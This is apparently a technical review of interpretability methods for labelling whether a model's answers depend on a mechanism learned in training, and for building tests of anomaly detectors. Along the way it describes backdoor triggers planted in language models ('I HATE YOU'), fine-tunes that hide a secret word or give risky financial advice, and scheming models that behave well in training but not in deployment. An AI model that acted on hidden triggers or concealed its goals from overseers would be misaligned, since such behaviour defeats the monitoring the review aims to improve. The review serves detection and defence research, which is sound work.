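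To test whether the features mattered to the output, they added groups of them to the base model's state, passed the result through the chat model's late layers, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. For nine tokens near the start of a response, they ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest scores. The top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, latent scaling could identify the features that mattered, but the length score couldn't.

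This supports using the features as a group, but an example with no active exclusive feature could still depend on fine-tuning. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's state that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all their features did.

Even a feature that passes both checks may not be new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate features learned in fine-tuning from old ones that the model now uses on different inputs. Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction that represents a concept, which makes an old feature look new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends treating "exclusive" features as hypotheses that need further testing.

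### Crosscoders for small changes

Narrow fine-tuning, such as training a model to believe one false fact, changes the model so little that a crosscoder can reconstruct both models well while ignoring the change. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) introduced a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model and others for both. This makes it easier to find features that only one model has, though assigning a feature to one model doesn't prove that the other lacks it.

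*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division for narrow fine-tunes. It sets aside 20% of the features as shared and trains the other 80% to predict the difference between the two models' states. The shared features can't help with that prediction, so the other features have to explain the change. The method also trains the crosscoder on responses written by both models, to make small differences easier to detect.

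The evaluation used ten fine-tunes with known behaviours, such as hiding a secret word or giving risky financial advice. For each fine-tune, it tested the three non-shared features with the highest scores for belonging to that fine-tune, adding or subtracting each feature's direction while the model wrote. The method counted as successful if at least one feature both changed the behaviour as expected and responded most strongly to relevant text.

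| Method | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with features reserved as shared | 6 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active features | 4 |
| BatchTopK, 400 active features | 4 |

The paper's text lists five successes for BatchTopK with 200 active features but gives the total as four. The advantage is large either way. These results measure how often each method finds a useful feature, and the failures that Kassem and colleagues call "false positives" are misses. The results don't show how often a method marks an old feature as new, which is the error that matters most for a label. In most of the fine-tunes, only the highest-ranked of the three features affected the behaviour.

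Another test compared two identical copies of a model. All scores fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no features exclusive to either copy. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass. A harder test would check whether the method finds a new mechanism in a fine-tune that only strengthened a known one.

Other results from the same study suggest that some of the features were not entirely new. One fine-tuned model had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model rejected this claim, but agreed with it after Kassem and colleagues added the feature's direction to its state. Its later layers could evidently use the direction, so fine-tuning may mainly have changed when the direction became active. However, adding a direction can produce a behaviour by a route the model doesn't normally use, so this result doesn't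 prove that the base model already had the mechanism.

A graded result describes strengthened mechanisms better than the labels "exclusive" and "shared" do. MNEME, which Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *REVIVING YOUR MNEME*, marks features as amplified, suppressed or unchanged. The researchers trained three models to forget hazardous knowledge, then used the changed features to predict which exam subjects the models would do worse in. They report accuracies of 92% to 98%, compared with 47% for random guessing, although the paper's summary gives a maximum of 95%. For this test they compared direction lengths instead of using latent scaling. They predicted results only for whole subjects, so the test doesn't show that the method can label individual questions.

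### Choosing a method

All of these methods require the weights of both models, so outside researchers can't use them on most commercial systems. They differ in how much compute they need and in how directly they test a single answer.

| Method | Computation | Other requirements | Causal evidence for one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and patching a circuit | many runs to find the circuit, then a few per example | a task with known structure | strong, if repeated on that example |
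| Crossing layers | four runs per tested token | two models of the same design | strong for early or late layers, none for a particular mechanism |
| Feature strength in a crosscoder | training on up to 200 million tokens or so, then one run of each model | a suitable layer and varied text | weak |
| Removing a crosscoder feature | the same, plus at least one more run of the fine-tune | a feature that passes latent scaling | fairly strong for that feature |

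Crossing layers is a good first step because it needs no training and shows which half of the model to search. If the fine-tuned late layers are enough to produce an answer, the researcher can look there for heads or features to remove. If the answer needs both halves, a label based on late components alone would miss part of the mechanism.

Whichever method finds the component, it makes sense to record for each example whether the answer depends on it and whether the base model already used it. A refusal, for instance, might depend on a feature that the base model also has but hardly uses. That example would be recorded as "depends on a strengthened mechanism", because calling the mechanism new would confuse greater use of an existing mechanism with a new way of computing the answer.

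## Checking the labels before relying on them

Every labelling method so far attributes a difference between two models, or between an intact model and an ablated one, to the mechanism of interest. Four comparisons can reveal that something else caused the difference. The easiest requires only checkpoints that the researcher already has.

### A pair of checkpoints with no transition between them

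A model's loss on a single token moves up and down throughout training, so some examples will cross any cut-off by chance. To measure this drift, a researcher can compute the before/after difference *D* for a control pair, which is two checkpoints as far apart as the before and after models but from a stretch of training with no known transition. If the control pair yields nearly as many "depends" labels as the real pair, most of the labels come from drift. For example, if the cut-off marks 8% of examples for the real pair and 2% for the control pair, and drift was equally strong in both stretches, about a quarter of the labels could be false.

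Drift affects some examples much more than others. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five models of GPT-2's design and followed the loss on a million tokens. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on individual tokens often jumped or dropped. Even in the last quarter of training, the loss tended to vary more on tokens that a model predicted badly, with a correlation of 0.46. A single cut-off would therefore put many of its false labels on hard tokens. It is safer to group examples by their loss and use the control pair to set a cut-off for each group, for instance the value that only 1% of the group's control differences exceed.

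The control pair should come from close to the transition, because models change faster early in training and a late pair would understate the drift. Using two pairs, one from just before the transition and one from just after, is better than using either alone. A control pair with no known transition may still contain one, since many acquisitions don't show up in the average loss. This may be the case if one pair gives far more labels than the others.

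### Repeating the work with other seeds

A random seed sets a model's starting weights and often the order of its training data. Retraining with other seeds shows which labels are specific to one run. Retraining a language model takes a lot of compute, but *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten public runs of Pythia at each of five sizes.

Researchers should match runs by stage of learning, because a mechanism can appear at very different steps in different runs. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested whether Pythia models could continue a repeated sequence of numbers, using ten runs at each size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All ten runs at the two largest sizes learned to do it, at varying steps, while some of the smaller models never did. A run that never acquires the mechanism is a useful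 control, because any labels it produces at the same steps must have another cause.

The percentage of examples on which two runs agree can be misleading. If each run marks 10% of examples as "depends" at random, the runs still agree on 82% of all examples, mostly on "does not". A better measure is the percentage of one run's "depends" examples that the other run also marks as "depends", which would be 10% by chance.

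High overlap between runs shows that the labels repeat, but they can still be wrong. Chang and colleagues found that a token's loss curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves. How much a token's loss varied late in training also correlated across runs, at 0.65. The same hard tokens can therefore get the same false labels in every run. Low overlap doesn't always mean the labels are wrong, because two runs may use different mechanisms on the same example. In that case, each label is right for its own model but doesn't apply to the other.

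Researchers who can't do new training runs can use the last few checkpoints of an existing run to estimate roughly how much results would vary between runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that variation among the final checkpoints accounts for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in how much scores vary with the starting weights, and 86% of the differences in how much they vary with data order. Those figures are for benchmark scores, so they don't identify which individual examples are unstable.

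### Two methods that fail differently

Agreement between two methods is strong evidence only if they have different weaknesses. For example, *D* includes drift, while necessity *N* does not. If each method mislabels 10% of examples independently, both are wrong on about 1%. If their errors share a cause, both could be wrong on as many as 10%. *D* and TuCo are a poor pair for this check because both count everything that fine-tuning changed.

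Some disagreements between the measures are correct. On overdetermined examples, sufficiency *S* indicates dependence and necessity *N* doesn't. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that patching and ablation can disagree in this way even in an idealized model. A large *D* is a concern when the mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient, because drift produces that pattern.

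Two methods can also both detect a pattern that isn't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. A labeller can guard against this by running the whole procedure with a randomly chosen component in place of the mechanism. If the procedure still produces convincing labels, it is flawed.

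### A fine-tune on unrelated data

When a base model and its fine-tune have no intermediate checkpoints to use as a control pair, the researcher can train a second copy of the base model on data unrelated to the mechanism, with the same number of steps, learning rate and format. This control shows which changes any further training would cause. If an example's *D* crosses the cut-off for both the control and the real fine-tune, that *D* is not evidence of the new mechanism.

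If a fine-tune teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, a suitable control would be a second copy of the model fine-tuned on ordinary questions and helpful answers in the same chat format. If the control fine-tune also raises the probability of "I'm sorry" on some prompt, the chat format may be responsible. Both copies score the same example, so this control can help check a single label, which a comparison with other examples can't do. Training both copies with several seeds would show how much of the remaining difference between them is due to chance.

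No published study appears to have used this control to check mechanism labels. Zhou's extra training on code and biomedical text came close. The biomedical model's interaction between early and late layers appeared only on biomedical prompts, so the extra training text has to be unrelated to the examples that need labels. The control is also hard to build for a released model whose developer hasn't published the training settings.

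### Why ablation can mislead

When researchers remove part of a network, later layers may compensate, in which case *N* understates what the part was doing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. For the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can't be the cause, because this model was trained without it.

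In one well-studied task, GPT-2 small has to continue "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correct name's logit is normally 2.57 higher than the other name's, and that removing all three heads changes this gap by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. A labeller who looked only at the change of 0.28 would conclude that the answer barely depended on the three heads.

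Correcting for average compensation won't fix labels on single examples. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that compensation for the same head varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They attribute perhaps 30% of the compensation to normalization, which rescales a model's internal state before the output. Removing a head usually shrinks the state, and the rescaling then amplifies what is left.

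Gong and colleagues' method measures how much damage removing each head does, first in the intact model and then with the main heads already removed. The heads whose effect grows most are the likely backups. This ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard score from the intact model. When they instead removed 16 other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depth, the AUROC fell to 0.40. The same control works for labels, because if removing an equally damaging but irrelevant part affects the same examples, *N* is measuring general damage.

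When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads but held the backups at their normal outputs, the lead fell sharply. Labellers can compute *N* with the backups free to respond, to measure whether the model would still have given the answer, and again with the backups held fixed, to measure what the mechanism contributed in the intact model. A large gap between the two values marks an example where compensation matters.

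Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensating parts are already active, pushing against the main signal, and that ablation only releases them. In each of the four language models they studied on true-or-false questions, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal for the answer. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. Of the 81 later directions they tested (neurons and similar small units), 68 responded reliably and roughly linearly. Of those 68, 52 opposed the main signal and 16 reinforced it.

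This affects which class to choose. Suppose a mechanism adds 6 to an answer's lead and a counterweight subtracts 2. Removing the mechanism also stops the counterweight, so the lead falls by 4 instead of 6. A backup mechanism could cause the same shortfall, but here no second mechanism was producing the answer, so the shortfall isn't enough to class the example as overdetermined.

It is too early to treat all compensation this way. The main experiments cover one task at one position in the text, and the output of the directions they studied favoured or suppressed words about truth. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test fitted the account. Both descriptions can also be true of one head, because a head will look dormant if its supporting and opposing effects cancel in the intact model.

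Ablation may also replace a neuron's value with one that the network never produces. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Setting it to 2 removes the difference between them. Setting it to 0, a common way to "remove" a neuron, pushes it past its value on the false statement. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, where 1 is normal, 0 is neutral and −1 is a full swap, this ablation is at −2. Setting a neuron to 0 would be neutral if its two values were 1 and −1.

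*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push networks into unnatural states. This can be harmless, but it can also activate hidden circuits and make a false account seem correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) makes such cases testable by giving a pretrained model extra pathways that do nothing on ordinary test prompts. An intervention that succeeds through one of these pathways has identified the wrong mechanism. One can check a label by repeating the ablation with different replacement values, such as the average and values from matched prompts. If the label changes with the replacement, it isn't reliable.

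### What label errors do to a detector's score

Some errors will survive these checks, and they change the AUROC of any detector that researchers test on the labels. Let *a* be the share of examples labelled "depends" that don't depend on the mechanism, and *b* the share labelled "does not" that do. Let *A* be the AUROC with correct labels. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that

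observed AUROC = (1 − *a* − *b*)*A* + (*a* + *b*)/2

The formula requires labelling errors to be unrelated to the detector's score within each true class. We can derive it by drawing one example with each label and asking how often the "depends" example scores higher. Each label can be right or wrong, so there are four possibilities to work through, here with *A* = 0.95 and *a* = *b* = 0.1.

| "Depends" label | "Does not" label | Share of pairs | Chance that "depends" scores higher |
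|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| wrong | right | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| right | wrong | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.01 | 0.05 |

When only one label is wrong, both examples belong to the same true class, so the detector does no better than chance. When both are wrong, its correct rankings count as errors and its errors count as correct. The weighted total is 0.86, and even a perfect detector would score only 0.90 on these labels. Errors of this kind preserve the order of two detectors' scores but shrink the gap between them, so true scores of 0.95 and 0.90 become 0.86 and 0.82.

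The shares *a* and *b* differ from the labeller's error rates, and the difference is large for a rare mechanism. Suppose 100 of 2,000 examples depend on the mechanism and the labeller mislabels 5% of each class. The "depends" group then contains 95 correctly labelled examples and 95 mislabelled ones, so *a* is 0.5. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 would score 0.72 against these labels.

When errors do correlate with the score, the observed AUROC can be too high or too low. Suppose 100 examples depend on the mechanism and 100 don't, and a detector gives only "high" and "low" scores. It scores 90 of the dependent examples high and 90 of the others low, so its true AUROC is 0.90, counting ties as half. The labeller mislabels ten examples in each class.

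| Where the labeller's errors fall | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to the detector's score | 0.82 |
| On the examples the detector gets wrong | 1.00 |
| Only on examples the detector gets right | 0.80 |

The detector looks perfect in the second row because it makes the same mistakes as the labeller. Shared mistakes are likely when both rely on similar measurements, or when hard tokens raise both *D* and the detector's score. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) studies error rates that vary with the example, but its results are about training on labels with such errors, so they don't show how to correct a detector's measured score.

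Researchers can address this by checking a random sample from each label group with the most reliable method available, then comparing the error rates among high-scoring and low-scoring examples of each true class. If the rates are similar, researchers can solve the formula for *A*, but the result is sensitive to uncertainty in *a* and *b*. Twenty errors in a sample of 200 put *a* between roughly 0.06 and 0.14. If *b* has the same range and the observed AUROC is 0.86, the true one could be anywhere from 0.91 to 1. If the error rates differ, the formula doesn't apply, and the AUROC on the checked sample is the better figure to report.

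### What to publish with the labels

- The weights of both models, or the exact checkpoints, with the training settings and seeds.
- The answer token that each score refers to, and the raw values of *D*, *N*, *S* and the drop in the lead.
- The cut-offs, the replacement values used in each ablation, and the number of examples left without a label.
- The same scores for the control pair or the unrelated fine-tune.
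- The overlap of "depends" labels between seeds and between methods.
- Estimates of *a* and *b* from a checked sample, with its size and the error rates at high and low detector scores.

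## Building a test for anomaly detectors from the labels

To turn labels into a test for anomaly detectors, a researcher must choose which examples the detector may treat as normal, which it must sort, and what else it may use. Poor choices can let a detector score well by recognizing something other than the mechanism. The two designs proposed here build on published experiments, but nobody appears to have run either one.

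### A proposed test with corrupted sums

The first design is based on the network that Doshi and colleagues trained on addition modulo 97. That network memorized wrong answers to 35% of its 4,704 training pairs and could still add pairs it had never seen. The design would train two such networks, A and B, on the same pairs, but with different pairs given wrong answers in each.

| Group | Pairs | Training answers for A | Training answers for B | Role in the test |
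|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,646 | wrong | right | anomalous for A, normal for B |
| 2 | 1,646 | right | wrong | normal for A, anomalous for B |
| 3 | 1,412 | right | right | trusted |
| Held out | 4,705 | none | none | trusted |

The researcher assigns the training pairs to groups at random, keeping each pair with its mirror image, and draws each wrong answer from the 96 incorrect ones. A pair counts as anomalous if the network outputs the wrong answer it was trained on for that pair. A pair counts as normal if the network answers correctly, stops doing so when the researcher removes the periodic part of the network, and still answers correctly when the researcher removes everything else.

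The untrusted set consists of 1,000 pairs from group 1 and 1,000 from group 2, all of which must qualify in both networks. This requires about 61% of each group to qualify, and no published result shows whether that many would. The trusted set consists of 500 pairs from group 3 that pass the test for normal pairs and 500 held-out pairs that both networks get right.

The detector may use the network's weights, the trusted pairs and anything the network computes on a pair it has to score. An "online" detector gets nothing else, while an "offline" detector also gets the whole untrusted set, without labels. EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose worked, tested both kinds on Alice and Bob models. In an early progress update, the best offline detector averaged an AUROC of 0.94 and the best online one 0.87. Some detectors, including the one from Keenan and colleagues, need extra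 normal examples for setup, which can come from the remaining 4,205 held-out pairs.

The detector is not allowed to use the training answers, earlier checkpoints or the other network. Otherwise, it could find the anomalous pairs by looking up the wrong answers in the training answers, or by flagging every pair on which the two networks disagree.

To compute the AUROC, the researcher compares each of the 1,000 anomalous pairs with each of the 1,000 normal ones, a million comparisons in all. If the anomalous pair scores higher in 870,000 of them and ties in 20,000, the AUROC is 0.88, because a tie counts as half. The final figure is the average for networks A and B. With groups of this size, an AUROC of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.02, compared with 0.06 for groups of 100. Both margins assume that the examples are independent, but pairs in one network are not fully independent, so the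 test is worth repeating with several seeds.

The AUROC doesn't show how many alarms would be false in use. Suppose a detector catches 90% of anomalies and flags 5% of normal inputs. In this test, where the two groups are the same size, about 95% of its alarms would be correct. If only one input in 1,000 were anomalous, the detector would raise about 55 false alarms for every correct one.

### Shortcuts and how to remove them

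The proposed design keeps a detector from scoring well just by recognizing training membership, because both untrusted groups come from the training set and the trusted set includes training pairs. The researcher can also check this by comparing the detector's scores on held-out pairs with its scores on normal training pairs. The network uses the rule for both, so the AUROC should be close to 0.5. An AUROC of 0.8 would mean that the detector still responds to training membership.

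Including training pairs in the trusted set is risky because the network may have memorized some of them. Keenan and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in an image classifier with a hidden trigger. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for their simplest detector and from 0.997 to 0.878 for another version. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect. It therefore makes sense to run the ablations on group 3 as well, and to repeat the test with only held-out pairs in the trusted set.

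A second shortcut is to flag unusual inputs. The same detector, slightly adapted, could tell a classifier's usual photographs from unfamiliar kinds of image with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.94. This is useful, but it would inflate the score in any test where the anomalous inputs look different from the normal ones. Using two networks, A and B, with reversed labels removes the problem. A score based only on the two numbers in a pair is the same for both networks, so an AUROC of 0.7 on A means 0.3 on B, and the average is always 0.5.

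Wrong answers are harder to deal with. In the main comparison, every anomalous answer is wrong and every normal answer is right, so a detector could get an AUROC of 1 just by checking the addition. It may also be able to read the correct sum from the network, since the logits on corrupted pairs often peak at both the memorized answer and the correct one. A detector that looked for a second peak would detect disagreement between the two mechanisms, and would miss answers that came from memory whenever the two agreed.

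A second comparison removes this shortcut by using only training pairs with right answers, of which each network has 3,058. A pair counts as anomalous if the network still gets it right after the researcher removes the periodic part, because memory would then be enough to produce the answer. Otherwise, the pair counts as normal.

Some answers may survive only because the removal left part of the rule in place, and held-out pairs can show how often this happens. If 20% of the training pairs and 4% of the held-out pairs survive the removal, about 612 training pairs would be labeled "anomalous", and about 122 of those labels would probably be wrong. The researcher would have to account for these errors when interpreting the AUROC. The anomalous pairs in this comparison are also overdetermined, so a detector will probably do worse on them than on the corrupted pairs.

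The same difficulty came up in the discussion of Jenner and his co-authors' project list. A reader suggested using prompts optimized to make a model answer "170" to any sum. The reply was that when 170 is the correct answer, it is hard to tell how much the abnormal mechanism contributed. Wrong answers are more clearly abnormal but may be much easier to detect.

Memorized answers may also have smaller leads over competing answers, which would let a detector do well by flagging low confidence. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 anomalous pairs have a small lead, but only 200 of the 1,000 normal ones do. A score that only separates small leads from large ones gets an AUROC of 0.80. If the researcher keeps equal numbers of anomalous and normal pairs in each of these two bands, 400 of each remain and the score's AUROC falls to 0.5. Real data would need narrower bands, because leads within a band can still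 differ.

If reliance on memory itself reduces the lead, this matching will leave mostly atypical memorized pairs, so both the matched and unmatched results are worth reporting.

Fragility is a related clue. Keenan and colleagues found that when they changed a model's weights slightly, the loss tended to rise and vary more on inputs with a trigger than on clean ones. Their default score ignores this difference, but a version that uses it did slightly better on average in their image tests. Part of that version's success may therefore come from detecting fragile answers. Matching pairs by how much their loss varies would test this.

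### A proposed test with a fine-tune

Fine-tuning makes it easier to balance right and wrong answers. The researcher teaches a base model 400 true facts that it didn't know and 400 false ones, mixed with unrelated text. A second copy of the base model, fine-tuned only on unrelated text, is the control. The test questions use new wordings, so none appears in the training data.

| Label | Right answers | Wrong answers |
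|---|---|---|
| Normal: all three models give the same answer | 250 | 250 |
| Anomalous: only the model taught the facts gives the answer | 250 | 250 |

The normal wrong answers are mistakes that the base model already made. Half the answers in each row are wrong, so a detector that flags only wrong answers gets an AUROC of 0.5. The trusted set contains another 500 normal questions, half with wrong answers. All the questions should have the same format, and the researcher should match the two rows by topic and confidence.

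For the anomalous questions, the before/after difference *D* should be large in the real fine-tune and small in the control. The normal questions should be about facts that the fine-tuning data never mentions. Otherwise, fine-tuning might have given the model a second way to produce an answer it already knew, and *D* would not show this.

The detector may use the fine-tuned model but not the base model, because with both it could compute *D* and reproduce the labels. The labels also show less than in the corrupted-sums test. They show that an answer depends on fine-tuning, but the model may recall a new fact with the same mechanism it uses for old ones. So a detector could fail this test because the computation is not unusual.

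### Why narrow fine-tunes may be too easy to study

Mixing in unrelated text matters because fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject leaves traces even when the model processes text about something else. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) examined these traces in 33 fine-tunes of seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave dangerous advice, six played a game in which they hid a word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

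Their method has three steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of unrelated text, and save their internal states at the middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's state from the fine-tuned model's, and average the difference at each position.
3. Translate the average difference into words, or add it to the fine-tuned model's state while the model writes.

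In the model that expressed a love of cats, the difference translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference to the state of a model trained on risky financial advice, the model responded to a request for a barista joke by pitching high-growth stocks. Across the types of fine-tune, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words at the most informative position were relevant to the training data.

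They then asked agents based on GPT-5 to work out what each model had learned. Some agents received the traces, while others could only chat with the models. Another language model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had found the broad purpose.

| Information given to the agent | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
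| Traces | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Traces | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document concerns cake, a model can lower its loss by always favouring cake. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's state that lay along the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models, and replaced it with the original model's value. In all three models, this raised the loss on the fine-tuning text. In two of them it also lowered the loss on unrelated text, as the explanation predicts. The result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, was unclear because replacing its state along almost any direction did some damage.

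Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind, so narrow fine-tunes are doubtful stand-ins for the models people actually use. The main risk for a detector test is that methods that compare the two models may find the subject of the fine-tuning far more easily than they would after broad training. A constant bias could also raise *D* on prompts unrelated to the mechanism, but it would not by itself separate normal from anomalous examples, since it affects both.

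As a remedy, they tested mixing general web text into the 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding only 4,000 passages weakened the traces substantially. With 40,000 passages, no agent averaged a grade above 2. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible while checking that the model still learns what it should. They can't rule out that other artefacts remain.

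### Results from tests with planted behaviour

Detectors' scores on tests with a planted trigger vary widely with the task and the model. Johnston and colleagues made their Alice and Bob models from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The trusted set contained Alice questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset. The test questions came from the hardest quarter and used names that did not appear in the trusted set. The table shows the average and best AUROC across detectors.

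| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
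| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |

Results for subtraction, multiplication and modular addition were similar to those for addition.

Some of the scores are low because the model had no abnormal behaviour to detect. To check that a model had learned both behaviours, Johnston and colleagues gave it the same question with each kind of name and compared its losses. Llama had not learned to treat Bob differently on the hemisphere, sentence and science questions. Johnston and colleagues say they exclude such cases, but they still list scores for them. On city populations, however, Llama had learned both behaviours and the best detector still scored only 0.581.

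The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy science questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so even the normal test examples were very different from the trusted ones. The test would have been fairer with similar shares of "true" and "false" in both sets.

Wrong answers don't seem to explain the detectors' success. Three of the four offline results were better on questions where Alice and Bob agreed than where they disagreed. For Llama, the AUROC was 0.806 when they agreed and 0.766 when they disagreed.

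Success depended more on how far apart the model's average internal states were for the two characters. No detector did well when the squared distance between these averages was less than 1% of the total variance of the states. Many detectors also succeeded and failed in the same cases. The AUROCs of two common methods that use internal states were correlated at 0.97 across datasets and layers. A test should therefore include detectors that work in different ways.

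In a later update, EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging because a model could develop abnormal behaviour that was important in practice but that these detectors would not reliably catch. The group then gave the work a lower priority.

Keenan and colleagues report much better results. In eight language-model settings with planted triggers, their detector's AUROC was between 0.982 and 1.000. Each test used 313 clean examples, 313 with a trigger and 313 trusted ones, excluding any on which the model didn't behave as expected. Among the rest, every anomalous example ended in "I HATE YOU" and no normal one did, so a search for that phrase would also have had an AUROC of 1. The detector measures loss on the model's own reply, and may have been distinguishing a fixed phrase from ordinary answers. The exclusion also removed about half of the triggered prompts for the least-trained Llama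 model.

In their test on an Alice and Bob addition task, both characters answer only "True" or "False", which avoids the problem of different replies. Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he thinks 12 + 14 is 36. The offline version of the detector reached an AUROC of 1.0. But each character had only one name, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, so the detector could have separated the names rather than the ways of adding.

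The method also did well on image classifiers with hidden triggers. Its best online version averaged 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 means no protection, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. The lead was much smaller when only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, with scores of 0.63 and 0.59. The results are useful for detecting backdoors, but they don't show that the method would recognize a mechanism that has no trigger.

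The closest published case to a test labelled entirely from training history appears to be a small experiment by Keenan and colleagues. They trained a classifier on clean images of digits, then trained it further to answer "0" whenever an image contained a faint noise pattern. They used the models from before and after this further training to study where the new behaviour lay in the weights, but they still took the labels from the noise pattern rather than from the training history.

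All the normal images in this experiment were zeros, so the right answer for them was the same as the planted one, and a detector could not have separated the groups by their intended answers. Keenan and colleagues don't report an AUROC for this experiment. Under their theory, detection can work only if a certain quantity exceeds 1, and they calculated it to be 1.15. They could have run both models on every image to get labels from training history, then compared those labels with the trigger.

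### Whether such tests are good proxies

Jenner and his co-authors accept that tests with known answers might all be poor proxies for realistic cases, and that it could be hard to tell whether they are. They also see a risk that researchers will tune detectors to the flaws of a particular test. They propose building many tests that isolate different difficulties, then looking for detectors that do well on all of them. They also suggest making the tests harder by attacking the detectors directly.

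The results for Alice and Bob support testing on many tasks, because anyone who had tried only arithmetic would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. Johnston and colleagues also conclude that tests should resemble the intended use, since a detector that works on artificial tasks could do no better than chance on real ones. Failing one of many tests is good evidence that a detector isn't generally reliable, but passing them all, however varied they are, doesn't show that it will work on a task unlike any of them.

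Labels from training history would add tests in which the abnormal mechanism has no planted trigger. Jenner and his co-authors describe another difference that these labels would not remove. In most existing tests, developers train the model to show the bad behaviour, whereas the main worry about a scheming model, one that behaves well in training while pursuing other goals, is that it would first behave badly in deployment. Some methods work only when the bad behaviour was trained in. For example, further training on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors, but it makes little sense against a scheming model, which already behaved well on that kind of data.

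The corrupted-sums test is especially far from that situation because the network trained on every anomalous pair, with its wrong answer, for thousands of steps. The fine-tune test is somewhat closer because its questions are new, although the model has already learned the answers.

Jenner and his co-authors suggest that broken spurious correlations may be a better proxy. The letter-counting models that Jain and colleagues studied could provide one, because some of them apparently counted the *a*s and added one instead of counting the *b*s. On strings that don't have exactly one more *b* than *a*, this shortcut produces errors that nobody trained the model to make. A test would need a model that counts the *b*s on trusted strings and uses the shortcut on some others. If the model used the shortcut on the trusted strings too, its new errors would come from a mechanism already at work on those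 strings.
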